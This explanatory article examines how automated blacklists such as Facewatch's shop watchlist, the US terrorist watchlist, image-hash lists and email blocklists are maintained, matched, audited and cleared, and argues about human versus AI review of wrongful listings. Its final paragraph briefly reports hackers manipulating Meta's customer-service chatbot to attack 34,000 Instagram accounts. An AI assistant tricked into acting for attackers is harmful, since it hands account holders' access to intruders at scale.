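# Who Maintains, Audits and Clears Automated Blacklists

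## What is an automated blacklist, and who works on it?

An automated blacklist is a stored list of people, accounts, files or addresses that software acts against. Each entry contains identifying data, such as a name and date of birth, a photograph or an internet address, and a label, which is the judgement somebody attached to that data, such as "suspected terrorist" or "spam source". A match occurs when the software finds that a traveller, face or message corresponds to an entry. It may lead to a search, refusal, ban or deletion. Automated blacklists are also called "watchlists" or "blocklists". The word "blacklist" is used less now because of its racist connotations, according to *Common Automation Models*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) for people who enforce the rules of online services.

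Such lists are used in very different settings. The US terrorist watchlist holds identifying details of people whom the government suspects of terrorism or of ties to it, and airport screeners, border officers and local police act on it. Child protection bodies keep lists of hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of child abuse images, so that platforms can recognise a known picture without storing it. Shops subscribe to facial recognition lists that trigger an alert when a suspected thief enters. Platforms keep the email addresses and device identifiers of banned users to stop them coming back. A default recorded in a credit file, the record of borrowing and repayment that lenders consult, can similarly lead to a loan being refused, though credit files are not called blacklists. Email blocklists hold the internet addresses of known spam sources, which mail servers check before accepting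 a message.

### Lists and classifiers

Many automated refusals involve no list. A classifier, for example, is a program that judges each case individually. People label examples as, say, abusive or not abusive, and the program learns to imitate their judgement on new material. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a study of automated image and sound analysis, points out that matching can find only what is already in the reference database, or slightly altered versions of it. Large platforms use both methods. In *Algorithmic content moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) discuss hash matching and predictive models together as the systems behind moderation at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

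Mistakes are usually easier to correct in a list than in a classifier. A mistake in a list usually comes from an entry, and somebody can find it, ask who made it and delete it. A classifier has no entry to delete, so its operator can retrain it or move a threshold, but a similar mistake may still recur. Classifiers also need more checking. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) reports that false alarms are rare when software matches known abuse images, but that tools that look for new images always produce a significant number, so services usually have people check the results before reporting anyone to the authorities.

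The distinction between a classifier and a blacklist isn't sharp, though, because a classifier's output often becomes a blacklist entry. Suppose a platform's classifier flags an account as a scam, and the platform bans the account and adds the owner's device identifier to its list of banned devices. The classifier may have been only fairly confident, but that uncertainty has usually been lost by the next sign-up, when the software checks whether the device is on the list. The same thing happens very quickly in email. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), a set of guidelines for people who run and use email blocklists, describes lists whose detectors catch an abusive address and add it automatically.

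Matching can also be strict or loose. With a strict hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so only an exact copy matches. A perceptual hash gives similar files similar fingerprints, so it catches resized or slightly altered copies. But it can also match a different file, sometimes because a malicious person built the file to match, as TSPA warns. Systems can match names and faces only loosely, because two people can share a name and a birthday and no two photographs of one person are identical. Somebody therefore has to decide how similar two entries must be to count as a match.

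### The life of one entry

Suppose that in March the manager of a pharmacy in Leeds thinks she sees a man pocket a packet of razor blades and walk out. His name is Martin Hale, but she does not know that. Both people are invented. The list she uses follows the rules in *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, as it stood in April 2025. This is the privacy notice of Facewatch, a British company that runs a facial recognition list for shops.

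The manager nominates Hale by uploading his picture with a formal witness statement. She is reporting what she saw in her own shop, but she cannot add anyone to the list herself. At Facewatch, the report goes to a maintainer, a person who adds, amends and removes entries. The maintainer checks whether the statement shows an offence and gives reasonable grounds to suspect Hale. Hale paid for the razor blades, but the receipt is in his coat and the maintainer reviews only the paperwork, so a sincere, well-written statement will pass even if it is mistaken.

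Other maintainers have more evidence or apply a different standard. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its report *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for the list, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, decides whether to accept each nomination. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion, though one part of the list includes people who don't meet it but have a connection to a suspect. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, the evidence is the image itself. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* reports that 17 analysts search for material and handle reports, while 14 assessors grade images and videos. In 2025 the charity assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the UK's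 national police database. Verification was evidently useful even for this police material, because a significant proportion turned out not to be criminal under UK law or showed someone who could not be identified as a child with complete confidence.

Once the maintainer accepts the pharmacy's report, software turns Hale's face into a numerical template and stores it with the reason for suspicion. Listing is often the only step that involves no person. The IWF's system creates a hash automatically as soon as an assessor enters the details. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list gained 317,101 images and videos this way in 2025.

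Then the entry goes out to the list's users. In a letter closing an investigation of Facewatch, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, called the shared national watchlist a key element of the service, in which one business uploads a suspect and other businesses receive the alerts. Facewatch limits these alerts to an area that depends on the shop and the offence. The people who made the entry and the people who act on it don't know each other. For email, Lewis and Sergeant hold whoever runs the mail server responsible for what the filter does with a blocklist. They reason that a list blocks nothing unless someone consults it, so its operator is publishing an opinion.

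In August, Hale walks into a supermarket in York and the camera captures his face. Facewatch runs a second algorithm over each possible match and sends an alert if the similarity is at least 99 per cent or one of its own analysts considers it a match. (According to the same notice, a trained employee checks every alert, which is hard to reconcile with that "or".) The guard who receives the alert is a match reviewer, a person who checks a match before or just after the system acts on it. The guard can see Hale in person, the stored pictures, the similarity score, the type of offence and any warning about violence, but not the pharmacy's witness statement, because each business can open only the incidents it uploaded itself. The guard can therefore judge whether Hale is the man in the picture, but not whether he stole anything. If the faces differ, the guard can click "no match", which removes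 the alert but does not amend the entry. Here the faces agree, so the guard correctly confirms the match and the pharmacy's mistake remains uncorrected.

Some matches never reach a human reviewer. Under *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, a platform that has enough confidence in its hash matching may remove matched content immediately, and human moderators should review an appropriate proportion of what the software detects. How much skipping review matters depends on the list. Almost no context would make a known child abuse image acceptable on a platform, but a human rights organisation may post a terrorist group's video to document a war crime. Removing that post would be a mistake even though the list entry and the match are both correct, and TSPA considers similarity matching alone unfit to avoid such mistakes.

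The supermarket decides what happens to Hale next, and its procedure may call for anything from no action to an intervention. Suppose the guard asks him to leave and the store bans him. Other lists also lead to a range of responses. One part of the terrorist watchlist keeps people off aircraft, another leads to extra screening at the airport, and a mail server can treat a listing as one factor in a spam score. Shops are moving towards faster and heavier action. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* covers a planned system that calls the police when one of the most serious offenders sets off a match. Alerts would arrive within four seconds, leaving little time for a person to check the match before the call goes out.

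An auditor might come across Hale's entry at any point. Auditors examine a list or its procedures without waiting for a request from someone on it, and they can notice patterns that a reviewer of single cases cannot, such as one shop whose reports are all suspiciously thin. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to keep an audit trail for every listing. Without one, an auditor can count entries but can hardly tell why anyone made them. Some auditors work inside the organisation. The IWF has a quality team of five who check assessments for accuracy and consistency, and it deliberately puts them under a different director from the rest of the hotline. Outside auditors can usually only recommend changes. GAO made 24 recommendations on the terrorist watchlist in March 2025, and by August it had closed one of them as implemented.

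Hale can challenge the entry if he can find out whom to write to. Shops that use Facewatch must put up signs, so he has the company's name, and he can ask for a copy of his data once he has proved his identity. (A traveller who suspects a terrorist watchlist entry has less information, because US policy is generally neither to confirm nor to deny one. The government runs a separate procedure, called redress.) Hale's complaint goes to an appeal reviewer, the person who decides a challenge to an entry or to an action based on it. The reviewer may be the first person to see both the witness statement and the receipt, and can uphold the entry or have it corrected or removed.

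Some email blocklists have no appeal reviewer and delete any address on request. Lewis and Sergeant defend this practice, arguing that a good detector will relist a real spammer almost at once. The practice depends on software being able to observe the offence again, which is impossible for what Hale did in March.

The last step is removal. A maintainer deletes the entry, every shop that was receiving alerts from it has to stop receiving them, and the supermarket has to lift its ban. Clearing, in the full sense, means correcting or removing the entry (or recording that a person is not the one listed) and also undoing what followed from it. Hale's entry would have lapsed even if he had never complained, because Facewatch keeps an entry for up to 12 months after the last recorded incident, or for two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing bodily harm or a threat of either.

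### Wrong entries, stale entries and wrong matches

Hale's is a wrong entry, one whose label was never true of the person or thing listed. The fix is to delete it, because waiting for it to lapse would leave an innocent man under suspicion for months. A single software fault can create many wrong entries, so an operator may have to delete many at once. Lewis and Sergeant commend an operator that switches off a faulty detector and deletes everything it had listed.

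If Hale did take the razor blades but has stolen nothing in the years since, an entry that is still live is stale, meaning that it was justified when the maintainer made it but no longer is. GAO gives the example of a person who has cut ties with a suspected terrorist; an email address may have a new owner. The remedy is to let the entry lapse, which doesn't require anyone to establish that the pharmacy was wrong. Expiry dates work without an investigation, but any fixed date is a guess about how long a label stays true. Lewis and Sergeant would make the period very short where a detector will quickly catch a repeat and long for domain names that belong to proven bad actors, and would periodically review entries that people made by hand. Image hashes rarely go stale in this sense because the image doesn't change, but the categories can. In October 2025 the IWF began grading some images as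 "exploitative" though not criminal, and re-examined a number that it had earlier assessed as lawful.

Or suppose the entry is true and current, but the system wrongly matches it to a man who only looks like Hale. Deleting the entry would take a real thief off the list. The stranger needs a record that he is a different person. The US government keeps such records for travellers. According to GAO, border officials can create an override record so that their system stops sending the same traveller for extra inspection, and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, has a Cleared List, whose members give a personal number when they book a flight. This is harder to do with a shop's facial recognition list. If someone is not on its list, Facewatch keeps his facial measurements for no more than an instant. That protects his privacy, but it also leaves the company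 without a stored template to recognise him as already cleared. The guard's "no match" dismisses only one alert, and the same man may well set off another the following week.

These cases look alike to the person being stopped, and official language does not always distinguish them. GAO uses "misidentified" both for people who share a name with somebody on the watchlist and for people who stayed on it too long. Some cases are mixed, such as those GAO mentions of innocent travellers whose identifying details ended up in a suspected terrorist's record. To the traveller, this looks the same as a wrong match, but an override record would leave the bad data in place. The maintainer has to remove the traveller's details from the entry and keep the rest.

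## How do wrong entries and wrong matches arise?

Some wrong entries begin with a mistake on a form. *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, a 2014 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerns Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University whom the US government kept off aircraft and later refused a visa to return. In 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, had filled in a form nominating her to terrorist watchlists. According to the legal website Just Security, the form required agents to tick the databases in which a person should *not* appear. Kelley did the opposite and so nominated Ibrahim to the No Fly list. He admitted the mistake at trial. He had meant to nominate her to something else, but its name is blacked out in the passage of the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List*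 (2014).

Courthouse News reports that Kelley's reasons for nominating her at all have never become public. The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred* points out that she belonged to a professional organisation, Jemaah Islah Malaysia, whose name sounds like that of the terrorist group Jemaah Islamiyah. Officers handcuffed and jailed her when she tried to fly. Kelley learned of his error only when lawyers questioned him for her lawsuit, about nine years after he made it. The government eventually conceded that she had never been a threat and should never have been on the No Fly list. According to an appeals court opinion on the US Department of Justice website, it had resisted her requests for evidence at every stage.

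Nobody had judged that Ibrahim belonged on the No Fly list, so there was no judgement to re-examine. Comparing her entry with Kelley's form would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed. A maintainer could have found it only by asking Kelley what he had meant. The form's design made things worse. A blank box presumably counted as a nomination, so an agent who overlooked one would put someone on a list, rather than leave them off as would happen with an ordinary form.

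### Mistaken and malicious reports

In other cases the form is in order but the report is untrue. Danielle Horan, who runs a makeup business, had to leave a Home Bargains shop in Salford on 24 May 2025 and another in Manchester on 4 June. The BBC's *Facial recognition error sees woman accused of theft* reports that staff at first gave her no explanation. She eventually learned that she was on Facewatch's list, accused of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll on 8 May. Saatchi and Quinn's *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban* adds that the report said she had left two multi-packs in her trolley while paying for her other shopping.

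Her bank account confirmed that she had paid for them. After she sent many emails, Facewatch reviewed the incident, agreed that she had stolen nothing and suspended the branches involved from using its system. It told her that it "relies on information submitted by stores". The facial recognition seems to have worked, despite the BBC's headline, and the mistake was in the entry, as in the invented case of Martin Hale.

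In a similar case, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff accused Byron Long of having stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that the shop's camera footage showed him paying for what he took, £7 worth of cat treats. Staff told him that the footage was due for deletion in three days. Facewatch can keep an entry for a year or more, so the evidence that would disprove an entry may disappear months before the entry does.

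Others have had trouble finding out what they had supposedly done. Ian Clayton, 67, had to leave a Home Bargains shop in February 2026 and got no answers by phone or email. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Clayton learned he had been wrongly linked to a shoplifting incident only after he formally requested his data.

A report can also be deliberately false. In May 2026 a former security guard at a shop that used Facewatch told The Guardian that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group that wants shops to stop using facial recognition, summarises the allegation in *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). One guard's account doesn't show how common this is, but it is plausible because Facewatch's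 maintainers review only the paperwork, and a false account of a theft can be as convincing as a true one.

The number of wrong entries is hard to estimate. Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that it had been in contact with 21 innocent people over the previous year, and in June 2025 it had told the BBC of more than 35 complaints. These figures cover only people who complained to the campaign group, so they leave out anyone who simply stopped going to the shop, and they may include some people who were guilty. The regulator's investigation did not settle the question either. In February 2022 the ICO told Facewatch that it had breached data protection law in several respects, including lawfulness, fairness and how long it stored data. Facewatch made changes, and the ICO closed the case a year later without taking action. The ICO did not list accuracy, which is a separate principle in that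 law, among the breaches.

### Matching on names alone

An accurate list can still harm people who aren't on it. The US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerns 8,185 people whose credit files contained an alert linking them to a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold lenders a service called Name Screen that checked customers against this list. As the Court describes it, software compared first and last names, and if both matched, TransUnion marked the customer's credit report as a "potential match". The software did not compare birth dates, social security numbers or middle initials, according to *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Nixon Peabody. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the Treasury's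 list. Their dates of birth, which a credit agency normally has on file, would have ruled out most of them.

In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California, and the dealership told him he couldn't because he was on a "terrorist list". His name was similar but not identical to one on the Treasury's list, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. TransUnion had reported only a "potential match", but the dealer treated it as confirmed. Because the alert was part of a credit report, the wrong match had the same effect as a wrong entry in TransUnion's own records.

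A jury awarded the group $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. The Supreme Court then decided that most of the group had no right to damages in federal court. Only 1,853 of the 8,185 people had that right, because TransUnion had sent their alerts to businesses, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021). The other 6,332 had the same false alert on file, but no lender saw it during the period the case covered. The ruling gives companies less reason to look for their mistakes before they hurt somebody.

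### Rare targets and long lists

Face-matching software has more information to work with than name-matching software, but it has to pick out a few listed people from a very large crowd. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police uses on live camera footage. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) drew on 401 actors, extras and police cadets who had volunteered to walk past cameras in busy streets in London and Cardiff, usually about ten times each. To measure false alerts, the laboratory compared their faces with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. The software raised an alert when the similarity score reached 55, a threshold that some police deployments have used. Seven of the nearly 4,000 walks set off a false alert.

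The laboratory tested a watchlist of 18,000 images, longer than any a police force has yet used live, and found roughly 1 false alert per 5,700 passers-by. It then scaled this result down to estimate the rate for shorter lists. Each face on a list adds another chance of a coincidental resemblance, so as long as false alerts are rare, a list one tenth as long should produce about one tenth as many. For a list of 1,800 images, that gives roughly 1 false alert per 57,000 passers-by. The software detected 89 per cent of the volunteers who were on the list, and the laboratory expects about the same rate for shorter lists.

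Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras, 10 of them are on the list, and the software detects 90 per cent of those 10, giving 9 correct alerts. With the long list, about one in 5,700 of the other 99,990 people triggers a false alert. That adds about 17.5 false alerts, so 66 per cent of the 26.5 alerts are false. With the short list, about 1.8 of 10.8 alerts are false, or 16 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure may be too high. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that University of Cambridge researchers tested the software in the field for Essex Police, using paid actors, and that it recognised only 50.7 per cent of the listed people at the same threshold. The lower two rows use 50.7 per cent.

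| Images on the list | Listed people detected | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 90% | 9 | 17.5 | 66% |
| 1,800 | 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 18,000 | 50.7% | 5.1 | 17.5 | 78% |
| 1,800 | 50.7% | 5.1 | 1.8 | 26% |

Two thirds of the alerts are false, even though the false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 is well within the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. This is because people who aren't on the list outnumber those who are by about ten thousand to one. At the College's limit, there would be 100 false alerts for every 9 correct ones. An officer who receives an alert should therefore start out doubting it, even if the software is excellent.

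Pruning a list cuts false alerts, but how much it reduces their share of all alerts depends on which entries are deleted. The calculation assumes that all 10 listed passers-by stay on the shorter list, so the 16,200 deleted images are of people who weren't going to walk past. If the police instead deleted nine in ten entries at random, they would also remove about nine of the ten listed passers-by. There would be 0.9 correct alerts and 1.8 false ones, so the false share would still be 66 per cent. The entries worth deleting are those that are wrong, out of date or for people unlikely to be in the area.

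Raising the threshold also helps. At 60, the laboratory expects 1 false alert in 20,000 with the long list, while detection falls only to 87 per cent. The false share in the same example would then drop to about 37 per cent. However, the estimated false alert rate rests on only two alerts, both for one person, and the seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people. False alerts thus seem to fall repeatedly on a few people who resemble someone on the list, and one of them who walks past the camera every day could be flagged more often than the average rate suggests.

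Real deployments may do better than the test. A regulator's audit revealed that Essex Police had paused its use of the software over possible bias. The force resumed in April 2026 and has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the test's rate of 1 in 57,000, about six false matches would be expected. The lists may have been shorter than 1,800 entries, the software may have improved, or the laboratory's rates may be too high for streets in Essex.

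### Who gets the false matches

False matches are more common for some groups than for others. The starkest figures come from a different system, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which police use to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for an unknown suspect's face. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers ran 3,914 searches for people who were not among the roughly 180,000 reference images, so any match was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned false positives in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.

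At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the system found only 91.9 per cent of the people who were in the database, down from 99.0 per cent. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The real database holds more than 19 million photographs, about a hundred times as many as the test did, so having no false positives in the test doesn't guarantee having none in practice.

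When police search custody photographs for a face, a false positive harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph. Most of the returned faces belong to the same demographic group as the submitted one, so the burden falls largely on Black and Asian people with a custody photograph. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that the government has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Meanwhile, police have reminded trained users of the manual checks meant to keep the bias out of investigations.

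These percentages apply only to Cognitec's software at that threshold. Carroll quotes them in an article about Facewatch as if they described facial recognition in general, but the laboratory's test involved neither Facewatch nor live cameras. Essex Police made a similar mistake with its threshold, since a score of 0.6 can mean different things in different programs. Big Brother Watch pointed out that the force had justified the threshold with the laboratory's results for software from another company, NEC.

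The laboratory tested the Corsight software that Essex uses and found no statistically significant difference between groups at threshold 55. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because three people (a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man) are far too few to reveal a difference. At threshold 50, with 180,000 images, the differences were significant. The false alert rate was 1.7 per cent for Black volunteers and 2.7 per cent for Black women, while no white volunteer had a false alert.

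The laboratory considers the software inequitable at threshold 50 with a list of 18,000, because the expected false alert rate for Black women is then above 1 in 1,000. It considers the software equitable at the same threshold with a list of 1,800. A shorter list reduces false alerts for Black women but doesn't change the ratio between their rate and everyone else's.

### The wrong person after a correct alert

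Staff sometimes remove the wrong person even when the entry and the match are both correct. On 27 January 2026, employees at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London told Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping. The Independent's *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error* reports that the alert was for another customer in the store at the time. Rajah sent Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of himself, and the company replied that he was not on its database. Facewatch had nothing to correct because there was no entry to delete or match to override.

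In another misidentification on 6 August, two managers at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich told Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. Facewatch said that its system had identified somebody else. According to International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*, alerts can stay visible on staff devices for up to an hour, by which time the person may be at the other end of the shop or gone. Staff then have to find a stranger from a photograph, a task on which people do poorly in experiments. LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch* reports that Arnold saw a monitor with a red circle around his own face as he left, which doesn't fit Facewatch's account very well.

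Facewatch and the shops blame human error for all of these cases. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, told The Guardian that the cases the newspaper had raised came from "human error in the way processes were carried out in-store". In Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*, Fisher calls them three extremely rare errors among more than 500,000 alerts a year. Sainsbury's adds that the system is 99.98 per cent accurate and that trained managers review every match.

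The companies may well be right that the software worked, but this is not very reassuring. International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* reports that the accuracy figure covers only the algorithms and Facewatch's own human check, up to the point when the alert reaches a shop worker's device. It therefore leaves out what happened to Rajah and Arnold, and presumably Horan too, since an alert that correctly recognises a woman who should never have been on the list would count as accurate. Fisher's three errors include only those a newspaper had found. If 99.98 per cent means that 2 alerts in 10,000 show the wrong person, 500,000 alerts a year would include about 100 wrong matches, not counting shop workers' mistakes.

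Fisher also says that the system should support human decisions, not replace them. But if people caused these errors, the human check meant to make the software safe is itself a source of wrongful accusations. A manager who compared faces more carefully might have spared Rajah, but would only have become more certain that Horan was the woman on the list. To protect Horan, someone would have had to check the till records before her picture went out to other shops. After the August incident, Sainsbury's paused the system in East Dulwich and promised more staff training, but kept its plan to add about 150 stores by the end of 2026.

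## Why is a person needed to clear an entry?

Sometimes no person is needed. An entry can lapse on a fixed date, and some email blocklists delete any address on request. Entries are harder to clear when the list's operator stands by the label and the person listed denies it. People who want a person to settle such disputes give four main reasons: the evidence that would refute the entry is often outside the system, software that re-examines its own decision tends to repeat it, some labels require judgement, and somebody has to be accountable for the result. Better AI weakens the first three reasons, but not the fourth.

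Much of the argument for requiring a person comes from two American law articles. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examines government computer systems that cut off welfare benefits, pursue parents for child support and pick out air travellers. Margaret Hu's *Big Data Blacklisting* (2016) argues that screening people against databases makes them "guilty until proven innocent", because officials act on the record and leave the person to disprove it. Both rely on due process, the US constitutional rule that the government must treat people fairly, usually by giving them notice and a hearing, before it takes away their liberty or property.

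### Evidence outside the system

Several of Hu's examples come from E-Verify, a US government system that employers use to check whether new workers may legally work. Juan Carlos Ochoa, who worked at a car dealership in Arizona, had been a citizen since 2000. E-Verify could not confirm his right to work, apparently because the State Department had never told the Social Security Administration that his status had changed. His employer fired him, and he lost his electricity because he couldn't pay the bill. Software would have got the same answer each time it checked the same record. It took a new naturalisation certificate, which reportedly cost him more than $400, to clear him.

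Jessica St. Pierre lost her job at a Florida telecommunications company in a similar way. After three months out of work, she found another job at much lower pay. A legal charity later helped her discover that the apparent cause was two spaces her employer had typed after her last name.

These cases show that a reviewer needs evidence the system didn't have, but not that the reviewer must be human. Current AI can read a scanned certificate or a bank statement, and it would have noticed St. Pierre's extra space in seconds if it had seen what her employer typed. A person who sees only the original file is no better placed than software, as Facewatch's listing of Danielle Horan showed.

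People keep an advantage over AI when someone has to collect the evidence. Lawyers had to question the FBI agent Kevin Kelley under oath to learn what he meant when he filled in Rahinah Ibrahim's form, because no document could have shown it. In a shop, somebody may have to search the till records or save the camera footage before it is deleted. AI could send the request, but an employee still has to be willing or obliged to answer it. Uploaded evidence can also be forged, so a human or AI reviewer sometimes has to check it at the source.

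The person listed also has to know what to disprove. Citron describes a Colorado benefits system that sent some applicants notices reading only "Eligibility Denied", and sent one family 71 conflicting notices in six months. In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, flagged for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but never told her which post had broken them.

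Many people never contest a listing. Hu reports that 85 per cent of E-Verify's mismatches went uncontested. Some of those workers presumably had no right to work, but some employers never told workers about the problem. Hu cites estimates of the share of mismatches that concern lawful workers, which range from 22 to 95 per cent, so failing to contest a mismatch is poor evidence that a worker had no right to work. An appeal reviewer can't help anyone who doesn't appeal. In the 1970s, the law professor Jerry Mashaw wanted agencies to check the quality of their own decisions because fair hearings alone would not make them accurate, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

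### Asking the same system again

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review some of its decisions, ruled on an account ban for the first time. It upheld the ban but criticised Meta's wider approach. More than 750 people had sent usable comments, many complaining that Meta had denied their appeals within moments. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concludes that appeals "are not effective" if a company runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs.

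If the software always gives the same output for the same input, running it again on the same data won't correct a mistaken ban. If its output varies at random, a second run will lift some bans by chance, including deserved ones.

A second run can do better if something has changed, such as the model or the information it receives. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material, but it turned out that hackers had seized them, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). If the hackers posted the material, checking the posts again would only confirm the violation, but the login history might show that somebody else was in control. Software can use that kind of evidence. Meta's *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI* (2026) describes a system that prevented an account takeover by detecting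 a new location, a changed password and an edited profile together.

People repeat the machine's answer too. Citron describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite reasons to doubt it. Benefits systems in Colorado, California and Texas produced vast numbers of wrong decisions even though staff reviewed and finalised each result. Citron concludes that such systems may differ little in practice from fully automatic ones. To counter the bias, she proposes training hearing officers to expect errors, making them explain in writing how far they relied on the computer, and requiring systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision. The danger of repetition is therefore a reason to want an independent reviewer who does not defer to the software.

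Suppose the independent reviewer is another model, which gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. A platform bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. The second model restores 90 of the 100 wrongly banned accounts, but it also restores 90 of the 900 that deserved their bans, so half of its reversals are mistakes.

The second model is more useful for choosing which cases a person should examine. A careful person could review only the 180 accounts that the two models classify differently, instead of all 1,000. Ten innocent users would still lose their appeals because both models misclassified them.

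That number grows quickly if the models make similar mistakes. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, 50 innocent users lose their appeals, and the models' agreement makes their guilt look more certain. Two models may well share errors if they learned from the same moderators' labels, even if different companies built them. A platform would have to measure how often the models make the same errors on cases where it knows the right answer, and would do best to give the second model evidence that the first one lacked.

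### Cases the rule did not foresee

Citron uses the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule settles the result in advance, for example by having an entry lapse after 12 months. A standard, such as "reasonable suspicion", leaves someone to weigh the circumstances. Citron argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for standards, or policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances software can't anticipate. She accepts that automation is better where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is a bigger danger than automation bias.

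Gilman recounts in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment benefit fraud, that an audit found 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, and that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. The system did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, which requires judging what someone intended. Poor judgement was only part of the problem, because the system also worked from incomplete data and calculated inaccurately.

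Labels on social media can also depend on context. Rachel Froio owns a Massachusetts restaurant popular with teenagers. Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’* reports that Instagram shut her account in January 2026 for alleged child sexual exploitation. Froio believes the cause was a video in which she praised her employees and wrote "love these kids". If she is right, almost anyone who watched the video would have seen the mistake.

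A good language model would probably do the same. Citron was writing in 2008 about programs that applied rules written in code. Meta's newer moderation tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Such models can read a caption in context, consider an excuse and apply a vague standard to a situation no programmer foresaw. This makes the argument from judgement much weaker than it was in 2008.

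People are still needed to decide what a label should cover. The Oversight Board has allowed some threats as figurative political speech, but it approved a permanent ban for a man who put a bullseye over a journalist's face. Drawing that line means choosing how much risk to accept for the sake of free expression, and a model's prediction of what moderators would say does not make that choice legitimate. Once people have drawn the line, software may apply it more evenly than they do. The Board acknowledges that detailed instructions can make reviewers miss obvious signs of harm, while broad discretion can lead them to different results on the same facts.

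The Board therefore wants human review to prioritise edge cases. But the software can only pass on the edge cases it detects. If it misclassifies Froio's video with high confidence, it won't flag it for human review. A user's written objection could bring the case to a person's attention, which is one reason to let people explain themselves when they appeal.

### Authority and responsibility

A reviewer who is sure an entry is wrong still needs the power to change it. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, says she could get replies only from chatbots, which couldn't resolve the problem. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again.

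Some users succeed by going around the procedure. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until The New York Times intervened. Two women in Maryland regained their accounts after a television station contacted Meta, according to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta acted on the threats against the journalist only after she had complained to employees she knew. Meta evidently had people who could correct mistakes, but these users didn't reach them through its ordinary procedures.

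A company can let software clear entries. Some email blocklists already delete addresses automatically on request, and Meta's support assistant can reset passwords and change settings. The risk is that someone will trick the software. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Attackers can fool human support staff too, but a trick that works on a chatbot can work on thousands of accounts before anyone notices.

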